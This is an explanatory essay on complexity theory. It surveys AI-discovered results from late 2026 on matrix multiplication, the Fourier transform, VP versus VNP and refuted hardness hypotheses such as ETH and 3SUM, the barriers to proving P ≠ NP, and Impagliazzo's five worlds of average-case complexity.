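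OpenAI's computer-checked proof in Lean rules out ω = 2, which many researchers had expected and which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed to have proved in September. Gasarch points out that nobody has proved the bound for Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers, though most experts expect it to hold there too. The theorem also doesn't cover approximate answers or matrices with special structure, such as those that are mostly zeros.

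The October algorithm also shows that a limit on one method need not be a limit on the problem. Since the 1980s, most progress on ω had come from the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, notes a proof that even broad generalisations of this method could not get below about 2.3078. An exponent of 2.25 therefore required a method outside that family.

### The Fourier transform and integer multiplication

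The discrete Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of its component frequencies. Computing the frequencies one at a time takes about N² operations in total. The fast Fourier transform, in use since the 1960s, reuses intermediate sums, so it takes only about N·log N.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a slightly faster algorithm, whose running time Aaronson (2026) gave as N·(log N)^0.9999999999999. For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, this saves a few millionths of one operation. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November OpenAI reduced the exponent of the logarithm to any value above one half and proved a matching lower bound. For about a million samples, log₂ N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so 21 million operations become 4.7 million, again ignoring constants.

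The proof applies to linear circuits, in which every gate multiplies two available values by fixed weights and adds the results. According to Kasanmascheff, it shows that if a circuit is too small, the transform it computes splits into two simple parts. Short paths through the circuit produce a part with few connections between inputs and outputs, and long paths produce a correction built from a few combinations of the inputs. The Fourier transform can't be split this way, so any linear circuit that computes it exactly needs at least a constant times N·√(log N) gates. It is still unknown whether a circuit can match that bound up to a constant factor.

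OpenAI's October release also included an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n·log n steps. Many specialists had believed n·log n was the best possible. Unlike the results on matrices and the Fourier transform, this one is only an upper bound, so a faster algorithm may still exist.

These results show that expert opinion about optimal algorithms can be unreliable when there is no proof. Researchers who expected ω = 2 overestimated how far matrix multiplication could be improved, and others wrongly thought n·log n was optimal for whole numbers.

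### VP ≠ VNP

The third problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. It concerns two functions of an n × n matrix, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all n! products of n entries, with one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

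The determinant and the permanent of a matrix have the same terms, but the determinant subtracts half of them, while the permanent adds them all. A 20 × 20 determinant has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving equations, computes it with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. The cancellations that make this possible do not occur in the permanent. If the entries are zeros and ones that record which worker can do which job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

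Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) defines VP as the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute by addition and multiplication. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP and the permanent is in VNP. VP and VNP are equal only if the permanent is also in VP, except in number systems of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and the permanent equals the determinant.

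Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that polynomial-size circuits cannot compute the permanent. Anthropic's bound is the stronger of the two. It shows that circuits for the permanent need a size of at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)), or equivalently n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)), for some positive constant c. The exponent in the second form grows with n, though very slowly, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

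Earlier in 2026, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* had singled out a lower bound of about n²·log log n as an exciting result. For n = 1,000,000, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, that bound is about 4 × 10¹², and Anthropic's is about 2 × 10¹⁶. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, a number with over 300,000 digits. The theorem rules out polynomial-size circuits but leaves room for algorithms far faster than today's.

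Fortnow explains in the same Computational Complexity post why this does not prove P ≠ NP. The permanent concerns counting solutions, which may be harder than deciding whether one exists. Algebraic circuits may also be much weaker than ordinary computers, because they can only add and multiply and cannot examine the bits of a number. One difference between logic and algebraic circuits is that deciding whether a two-layer logic circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but feeding random numbers to an algebraic circuit in VP is a quick way to test whether it computes anything other than zero.

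### Three barriers to a proof of P ≠ NP

A proof of P ≠ NP would have to cover every polynomial-time program, including those that manipulate bits. Theorists have proved that three broad families of methods cannot produce such a proof.

The oldest barrier is relativization, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay discovered in 1975. It involves an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. Some oracles make P and NP equal. For example, with an oracle that solves any problem needing only a polynomial amount of memory, P and NP both become exactly the class of those problems.

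Other oracles make P and NP different. One such oracle answers whether a given string is on a secret list, and the problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. A listed string is a certificate that takes one query to check. But a polynomial-time program can make only polynomially many queries, and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. The designer of the list can answer no to all of the program's queries. If the program then outputs that the list has no string of that length, the designer adds one it never queried; otherwise the designer adds none. The designer repeats this for every polynomial-time program in turn, at ever greater lengths, so each program gives a wrong answer at some length.

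Many proof methods work equally well whatever oracle is available. Diagonalization, which constructs a problem that differs from what each program in a list computes, is usually one of them, because a program that simulates another can forward the other's queries to the oracle. If such a method proved P ≠ NP, the proof would also apply with the first oracle, where P and NP are equal. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, concludes that such methods cannot settle whether P equals NP.

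Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. Many proofs of lower bounds on circuit size use a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. Any function shown to have the property therefore needs a large circuit. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a computer can check the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values.

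This approach cannot succeed if sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, so none of them has the natural property that such a proof relies on, while many truly random functions do. Testing for the property would therefore distinguish the two, as a fast algorithm for MCSP would. This means that a natural proof that some NP problem needs circuits larger than any polynomial would also provide a way to break pseudorandom functions.

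The algebrization barrier applies to a technique that overcame relativization in the early 1990s. The technique turns logical formulas into polynomials, so "x and y" becomes x·y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it also has values at 2, 3 and other numbers, which a proof can use. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson considered oracles that also answer questions about these polynomials. They showed that the known uses of the technique still work with these oracles, and that some of the oracles make P and NP equal while others make them different. Combining the technique with diagonalization is therefore not enough to settle P versus NP.

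The VP ≠ VNP proofs compress the problem and then finish with diagonalization. Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. Diagonalization can target one specially constructed function, so it doesn't need a property that most functions share. He also expects an explanation of how the proofs avoid an algebraic form of relativization, but could not yet give one. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to avoid all three barriers in the ordinary Boolean setting. The barriers do not show that such a proof is impossible, just as the limits of the laser method did not prevent a better algorithm for matrix multiplication.

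### Is a proof near?

In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (10 June 2026), Fortnow predicted that neither humans nor machines would settle whether P equals NP in his lifetime. His main reason was that polynomial-time algorithms can work in ways unrelated to the problem they solve. He gave the example of an absurd test for whether a network contains a large group of members who are all connected to each other. The test computes numbers called eigenvalues from the network's table of connections and compares those at positions given by prime numbers. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out this test and infinitely many others, and Fortnow knew of no way to handle general programs except by simulating them.

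One reader commented on the post that Turing's short proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms. Another replied that ruling out all algorithms, even those with unlimited time, is much easier than ruling out only the fast ones. The relativization barrier supports the second reader, since it shows that arguments like Turing's are not enough to settle P versus NP.

On 24 November, Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP is true at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point after the VP ≠ VNP result. A day later, after the matrix and Fourier results, he wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He had never expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

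In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (4 November 2026), Fortnow gave up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still predicted that P versus NP would need new techniques that AI would not find on its own. He repeated this prediction in Computational Complexity on 3 December, after the new lower bounds, and compared using language models on the problem to sending cavemen to the moon.

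The November results weaken part of Fortnow's case. In June he advised against attempting P versus NP in Lean, partly because he could not get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Less than six months later, two companies published Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP. His central argument is less affected, because the new bounds apply to arithmetic and linear circuits, not to general programs. Fortnow also suggested easier problems to try first, such as proving that no algorithm solves SAT in quadratic time. Proving that would be better evidence that P ≠ NP is within reach than another algebraic result would be.

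### Knowing where to stop

A lower bound can save a designer from a hopeless search. In the Swedish travelling salesman problem, Helsgaun's tour was 855,597 units long. By June 2003, according to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528. Nobody yet knew whether Helsgaun's tour was optimal, but it could be shortened by at most 69 units, less than 0.01 per cent, so a delivery company could have stopped searching. This bound was on the length of the route, but designers can use bounds on running time in the same way.

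Even a simple bound can show how much room is left for improvement. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson reports that its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Reading the input already takes that long, so only the constant factor can still improve. Anyone hoping for an exponent of 2.2 for matrix multiplication can now stop looking among exact arithmetic circuits and work on constant factors or approximate methods instead.

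## Unproved hardness assumptions and how they have held up

For most problems, no one has proved a lower bound that would let a designer know when to stop looking for a faster algorithm. Theorists have instead relied on conditional lower bounds, in which they assume that a well-studied problem is hard and prove that a faster algorithm for a new problem would also speed up the well-studied one. P ≠ NP is the best-known assumption of this kind, but it is too coarse to distinguish n² from n^1.9, or 2ⁿ from 1.1ⁿ. Since the 1990s researchers have therefore adopted more precise assumptions, and a large part of the theory came to depend on five of these. In October 2026, AI models refuted four of the five and proved the other.

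### From SAT to pairs of vectors

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (Strong ETH) concerns k-SAT, in which every clause has at most k variables. For each fixed k, algorithms faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables have long been known, but their advantage shrinks as k grows. Under Strong ETH this is unavoidable, because for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. For example, k-SAT could not be solved in 1.999ⁿ steps for every k.

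The assumption has consequences for a task that seems unrelated to logic. Given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to find two vectors, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. Such vectors are called orthogonal, because multiplying them position by position and adding the products gives zero. Checking every pair takes N² comparisons. A cleverer method might need only N^1.9 steps, or N^(2−ε) for some other fixed ε > 0.

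Suppose one does, and take a SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. Split the variables into two halves, so that each half has 2^(n/2) assignments. For each partial assignment, write a vector whose entry for each clause is 0 if the partial assignment satisfies that clause and 1 if it does not. Two partial assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when every clause has a 0 in at least one of the two vectors, which means the vectors are orthogonal.

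For the four-variable formula (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d), with a and b in one half and c and d in the other, the vectors are:

| a, b | Vector | c, d | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0001 | true, true | 0101 |
| true, false | 0101 | true, false | 0110 |
| false, true | 0010 | false, true | 1000 |
| false, false | 1000 | false, false | 1010 |

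Nine of the 16 pairs are orthogonal, one for each satisfying assignment. For instance, 0001 and 1010 have no 1 in the same position, so the formula is true when a and b are true and c and d are false.

Each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so a method that takes N^(2−ε) steps takes 2^((n/2)(2−ε)) = 2^((1−ε/2)n). Writing down the lists takes only about m·2^(n/2) steps, so the whole procedure would decide SAT in 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, apart from a factor polynomial in m, however long the clauses are. Strong ETH rules this out, so if it is true, no method for finding orthogonal pairs beats N² by any fixed power of N. With 100 variables, each list has about 10¹⁵ vectors, and an N^1.9 method would take 2⁹⁵ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, a 32-fold saving that would grow with the number of variables.

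Nobody has proved the N² bound without relying on an unproved assumption. The derivation still gives designers a reason to stop looking for a faster algorithm, because any algorithm that beats N² would also give a faster algorithm for SAT than decades of research have produced.

### The other four assumptions

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is weaker than Strong ETH and more widely used. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. The constant has to be the same for every algorithm, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, so a series of algorithms whose constants approached zero would have refuted it.

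ETH let theorists quantify the hardness of NP-complete problems. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a graph whose number of vertices is proportional to the formula's length, then under ETH the graph problem needs time exponential in the number of vertices. If the number of vertices instead grows with the square of the formula's length, as it does for round trips through networks drawn without crossing lines, the bound drops to time exponential in the square root of the number of vertices. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

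3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM conjecture is that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0. If the conjecture is true, many problems in geometry also need about n² steps. For example, one can turn each number x into the point (x, x³). Three different points on this curve lie on a straight line exactly when their x-values add up to zero, so a fast test for three points in a line would also solve 3SUM quickly.

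All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two of n places, given the lengths of the direct links. The matching conjecture is that this takes about n³ steps. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) list many problems that are equivalent to APSP, meaning that either all of them have algorithms that take n^(3−ε) steps for some ε > 0 or none does. These problems include finding the second-shortest simple route between two places and computing how many changes it takes to turn one tree-shaped structure into another, which biologists use to compare folded RNA.

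Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about approximately solving a list of equations of the form x − y = b, in clock arithmetic with a large fixed number of hours. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable and using the equations to work out the others. This method can fail when only 99 per cent of the equations can hold at once, and the conjecture says that finding values that satisfy even 1 per cent is then NP-hard.

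Theorists used the Unique Games Conjecture to argue that some simple approximation algorithms are the best possible. Suppose a city wants to watch every road by placing as few guards as possible at junctions. A simple method picks any unwatched road, puts a guard at both ends, and repeats until every road is watched. The roads it picks share no junctions, so any solution needs a different guard for each of them, and the method never uses more than twice the minimum. Khot and Oded Regev showed that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard.

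### How the new 3-SAT algorithms work

OpenAI published its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own within hours. Interia reports that both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October.

For every fixed k, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) steps, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". If the number of clauses is at most proportional to n, the bound improves to 2^(O(n/√log n)). Aaronson (2026) gave the running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) on the day of the announcement. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. That bound still refutes ETH. For any positive constant c, the new exponent is smaller than c·n once n is large enough, so ETH is false. Strong ETH implies ETH,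 so it is false too, at least in the form given above.

Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is easier when the formula splits into independent parts. If 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, one can count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the results, which takes 2·2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split, because their clauses connect every part with every other. OpenAI's algorithm therefore works with altered formulas that do split, and uses them to calculate the count for the original.

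Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain this with the formula (x or y) and (y or z), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. They score each clause with a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Both clauses contain y, and in the second they replace it with the blend (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is an adjustable number. Multiplying the two scores and summing over all assignments gives 5 − 2T.

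At T = 0 this is the correct count, 5. At T = 1 the altered clause contains only z, so the formula splits into two independent parts. Three assignments satisfy "x or y" and one satisfies the clause about z, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes linearly with T, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 give 5 at T = 0.

In a large formula the curve bends more, so the algorithm needs the curve's values and rates of change at several settings of T. Every setting leaves some links between groups. Clauses that still involve another group depend only on summaries of that group, such as how many of its variables are true, and the algorithm goes through every combination of summaries. Smaller groups are quicker to count but require more summaries, and using fewer settings of T requires more rates of change. In OpenAI's construction, all of this work takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

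Anthropic's algorithm is recursive, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) analyses it in detail. The algorithm converts the formula into a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits. The slow part is checking that both nodes in each pair agree on their shared string. The algorithm rewrites these checks as a sum of simpler terms with plus and minus signs, merges nodes into groups, and repeats the process on the groups. Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, so log K doubles, while the exponent falls by a factor of √2. Over many levels the exponent falls by a factor of about √log K, which explains the √log n in the running time.

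### Where the curves cross

Before October, the best guarantee for 3-SAT was about 1.307ⁿ steps, from a randomised algorithm called PPSZ after its four inventors. With constants ignored and natural logarithms, exp(n/√log n) is smaller than 1.307ⁿ only above about 1.14 million variables, where both step counts have about 133,000 digits. With 100 variables and a billion steps a second, 1.307ⁿ steps would take seven minutes and exp(n/√log n) steps about 5,500 years.

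The crossing point depends heavily on which terms one ignores. With base 2 instead of e, the curves cross at about 800 variables. Also including the log log n factor from the bound for general formulas moves the crossing to about 10⁷⁹. Constants can have an even larger effect. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, it would beat trying all 2ⁿ assignments only above about 10¹²⁶ variables.

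The refutation concerns how running time grows as the number of variables increases without limit, and it has not made any SAT solver faster. Majdoddin traced the constants in Anthropic's proof, reduced them where possible, and estimated that the algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. Better constants would not make the algorithm practical, since Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm in a broad class that includes it can beat the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

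### 3SUM and shortest paths

By 1 November, when Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) published the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had presented a single algorithm that refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and APSP in n^2.9995.

A single algorithm could do this because theorists had already reduced both problems to finding which links in a sparse graph belong to a triangle. This is equivalent to multiplying an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, with D much smaller than N, when only some of the N² entries of the product are needed. If N²/√D entries are needed, computing them one at a time takes about N²·√D steps, and computing the whole product takes about N². Claude's algorithm modifies a 1982 matrix multiplication method by leaving out operations that contribute only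 to unneeded entries. It takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of the full product.

Theorists had built those reductions as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Once it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and dozens of other problems. Chan, Itakura and colleagues soon found a different way to solve 3SUM faster in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026). They also refuted the corresponding conjecture about finding k numbers that add up to zero, for every odd k.

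An earlier reason for doubt was a theorem, discussed in *The 3SUM Assumption Is Wrong* (Lipton, 2014), that 3SUM needs only about n^1.5·√log n comparisons, ignoring the work of choosing them. For a million numbers that is about 4.5 billion comparisons, against a trillion steps for the textbook method. The theorem did not supply a faster algorithm, but it showed that any need for n² steps would have to come from working out what to compare.

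The new savings are tiny for now. If we ignore constants, n^1.9992 is about 1 per cent less than n² for a million numbers, and n would have to be about 10³⁷⁶ to halve the work.

### Unique Games turns out to be true

*New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reviews OpenAI's release of 6 October, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof with Khot and other specialists. In the abstract of a talk on Aaronson's blog, she describes the main innovation as a new code. Hardness proofs of this type encode a value as a long, redundant string, so that a few spot checks can expose a bad encoding. Earlier attempts used two standard codes and got stuck. The new code, which Moshkovitz calls "Hadamard with a noise test", avoids the limitations of both.

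The proof removes an assumption from every result that depended on the conjecture. For example, the 1.99 bound for placing guards now follows from P ≠ NP alone.

### What a lost lower bound leaves behind

After the refutation of ETH, a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant". Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the refutation could affect about 50 of his own papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* quotes him calling the result "really cool and terrible at the same time". Paturi was calmer, telling AFP that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear.

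Paturi's view has held up well. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, went back to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They proved that it is equivalent to the following statement: for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99, n^0.999 and every other power of n below 1. Most of the old bounds therefore survive with a slightly smaller exponent. In the table, o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n:

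| Problem | Running time that ETH excluded | Running time that SH excludes, for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Colouring a graph of n vertices with three colours | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip in a network without crossings | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^o(k·log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The last row shows a bound that ETH implies but SH does not. The k × k Clique problem gives k rows of k points and asks for one point from each row such that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes kᵏ attempts, or about 10²⁶ when k is 20. ETH implies that no algorithm can do much better. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ steps, or about a million when k is 20. Keeping the stronger bound requires assuming it separately, as the computer scientist Stefan Szeider has proposed.

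Brunner and colleagues confirm that a form of Strong ETH is also still open, namely the hypothesis that SAT takes about 2ⁿ steps when clauses can be any length. Majdoddin gives the exponent in Anthropic's bound as proportional to k²·n·log log n/√log n, where k is the maximum clause length. The factor k² is harmless when every clause has at most three variables, but it makes the bound useless when a clause can contain every variable. The derivation for orthogonal vectors places no limit on clause length, so it still works from this version of the hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm does not speed up orthogonal vectors either. However, a stricter bound for much shorter vectors relied on fixed k and no longer has that support.

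Losing a lower bound does not by itself give a faster algorithm. An ETH-based bound for a problem B comes from a reduction from 3-SAT to B. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would remove the basis for that bound, but using it to solve B would require an efficient reduction in the other direction, from B to 3-SAT. For 3SUM and APSP, the breakthrough came in the triangle problem that both reduce to, which is why the speed-ups spread so quickly.

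*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of both outcomes. The guard-placing problem has a compact translation into 3-SAT, so it now has an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps. No such translation is known for several problems whose solutions must form one connected piece. A natural way to express connectedness in logic uses about n·log n variables, which makes the exponent in the new bound larger than n, so the bound is worse than trying every subset.

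Strassle (2026) gives a more general speed-up in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. A nondeterministic machine is an imaginary computer that can guess, and it accepts an input if some sequence of guesses works. Strassle showed that an ordinary computer can simulate t steps of any such machine in 2^(O(t·log log t/√log t)) steps. Every problem in NP can therefore be solved a little faster than by trying every sequence of guesses, if the running time is measured against the number of steps it takes to guess and check a solution.

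### How far to move on P versus NP

In Gasarch's polls of theorists, the share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. These figures measure opinion, and all three polls were taken before four respected hardness assumptions were broken in a single month.

Aaronson's "scientific case" for P ≠ NP is a better argument than a head count. Researchers have found thousands of polynomial-time algorithms and thousands of NP-hardness proofs, but never both for the same problem, even where the two come extremely close. For example, when every clause in a formula has exactly three variables, a random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, and a simple algorithm can guarantee that share. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even for satisfiable formulas. If P = NP, there is no real boundary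 at seven-eighths, and it would be a strange coincidence that algorithms and hardness proofs stop at exactly the same number. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture adds many more boundaries of this kind, including the factor of two for guards.

Lipton has argued for years that theorists are too sure of P ≠ NP, given how often the field has guessed wrong about what is possible. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH, told AFP that he felt vindicated by the refutation. Williams also said that computer scientists should now give more weight to P = NP, according to a summary by Claude reproduced in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*. Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thought process.

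ETH implies P ≠ NP, so anyone who believed in ETH had an extra reason to believe in P ≠ NP, and that reason is gone. The effect depends on how firmly they believed in ETH. Suppose someone gave P ≠ NP a probability of 97 per cent and ETH 40 per cent. ETH was false in 60 of every 100 scenarios this person considered possible, and P ≠ NP held in 57 of those 60, so the new probability is 95 per cent, the same drop as Aaronson's. Someone who also started at 97 per cent but gave ETH 90 per cent would have to drop to 70 per cent.

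This calculation uses only the fact that ETH is false, though, and it also matters by how little it failed. Brunner and colleagues describe a series of weaker assumptions to fall back on if SH fails too. For a million variables, with constants ignored, the step counts at each stage would be roughly:

| Running time for SAT | Steps for n = 1,000,000 | What such an algorithm would show |
|---|---|---|
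| 1.307ⁿ | 10^116,000 | Best guarantee for 3-SAT before October 2026 |
| exp(n/√log n) | 10^117,000 | ETH is false |
| 2^(n^0.9) | 10^75,600 | SH is false |
| 2^√n | 10³⁰¹ | SH is false by a wide margin |
| 2^((log₂ n)²) | 10¹²⁰ | Every NP problem has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial |
| n³ | 10¹⁸ | P = NP |

The October algorithms reached the second row, which is no improvement at this size. Majdoddin also proved that one family of similar recursions cannot reach the third. Slightly subexponential algorithms are roughly what one would expect if P ≠ NP and ETH was a little too strong. They would also be a natural first step if P = NP, so they are not evidence against P = NP. But they show no progress towards the bottom of the table.

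Four failures out of five is not a fair estimate of how often hardness assumptions go wrong, because a tiny improvement was enough to refute each of the four that failed. ETH, Strong ETH, 3SUM and APSP all ruled out improving on the known kind of running time by even a small power or a slowly growing factor. P ≠ NP can survive any number of improvements of that size. The refutations do weaken one popular argument for P ≠ NP, that many clever people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. Clever people had also looked for a better 3SUM algorithm for decades, and one existed. Lowering confidence in P ≠ NP by a few points, as Aaronson did, seems reasonable for someone who relied mainly on the matching boundaries and did not firmly believe ETH. Someone whose confidence came mostly from the long history of failed attempts should lower it by more.

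## Typical cases, and the evidence from cryptography

P ≠ NP does not determine how often hard inputs come up in practice. That depends on where the inputs come from, which differs between scheduling flights, breaking codes and designing algorithms.

For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points can be built by tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to link it. Four points that are all linked to one another need four colours, so a program that finds four such points can stop and answer no. There are 3,921,225 ways to pick four points, and each group has one chance in 64 of being fully linked, so the average network built this way contains about 61,000 of these groups. A simple search finds one almost immediately. The same search may be useless for a school timetable,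 whose links follow a pattern. Theorists therefore have to specify the distribution of inputs when they discuss average-case hardness.

### Making a puzzle together with its answer

Cryptographers need puzzles that are almost always hard and whose answers they already know. A one-way function f provides both. A computer can evaluate f in polynomial time, but if someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every polynomial-time algorithm almost always fails to find an input that produces f(x). More exactly, the algorithm's chance of success eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every positive k as the length n of x grows.

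Multiplication is the classic candidate for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for the factors. Random whole numbers would be a poor choice, because their product is even three times out of four and so has 2 as a factor. Cryptographers use large primes instead, which are easy to find because there are fast tests for primality.

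Multiplying two 125-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications. Recovering two such primes from their product took 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). At a billion steps a second, that is about 10²⁰ steps. The encryption system RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on this difference. Its public key contains the product, and anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private key.

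If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. Any candidate f is easy to compute, so it is easy to check whether a given x satisfies f(x) = y, and P = NP would mean that a fast algorithm could also find such an x. But P ≠ NP could hold even if there are no one-way functions, and factoring, which is not known to be NP-complete, could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo sorted these possibilities into five worlds in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995). He illustrated them with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who is supposed to have added the numbers from 1 to 100 in moments. In the story, Gauss's teacher wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the class can check.

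In Algorithmica, P = NP, or something just as useful is true, such as that every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm. The teacher therefore has no chance, and almost no encryption is safe. One exception is combining a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, because every possible message then fits the encrypted text equally well. If the polynomial were small, finding an algorithm would mostly mean writing the specification, as in Gödel's letter.

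In Heuristica, P ≠ NP, but fast algorithms solve typical inputs from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Generating encryption keys is one such source, so encryption fails here too. Hard problems exist, but the teacher needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it. Algorithm design would still be NP-hard, but this would hardly matter because a machine could handle nearly all requests for new algorithms.

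In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. The teacher can easily set problems that defeat Gauss but can't produce the answers. People can neither solve these problems nor use them to hide information. Ordinary requests for algorithms might be hard to meet. Liu and Pass's theorem gives an odd exception, though one of little use to algorithm designers. Without one-way functions, it would be easy to compute the length of the shortest fast program for typical random strings.

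In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so it is possible to quickly generate hard problems along with their solutions. This lets people who already share a secret key exchange encrypted messages, and it lets anyone sign documents digitally, but two strangers can't agree on a secret over an open line. Pseudorandom functions also exist, so no efficient method can infer every short, fast program from examples of its outputs.

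Gauss does worst in Cryptomania. While he listens to everything they say, the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem whose answer they both know but he cannot find. This is public-key cryptography, which lets a shopper send a card number securely to a website without first meeting its owner. Finding algorithms is at least as hard as in Minicrypt, and even some problems with a lot of mathematical structure, perhaps including factoring, have no fast algorithm. Most theorists think we live in Cryptomania, though nobody has proved it.

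### Why codes are unusual evidence

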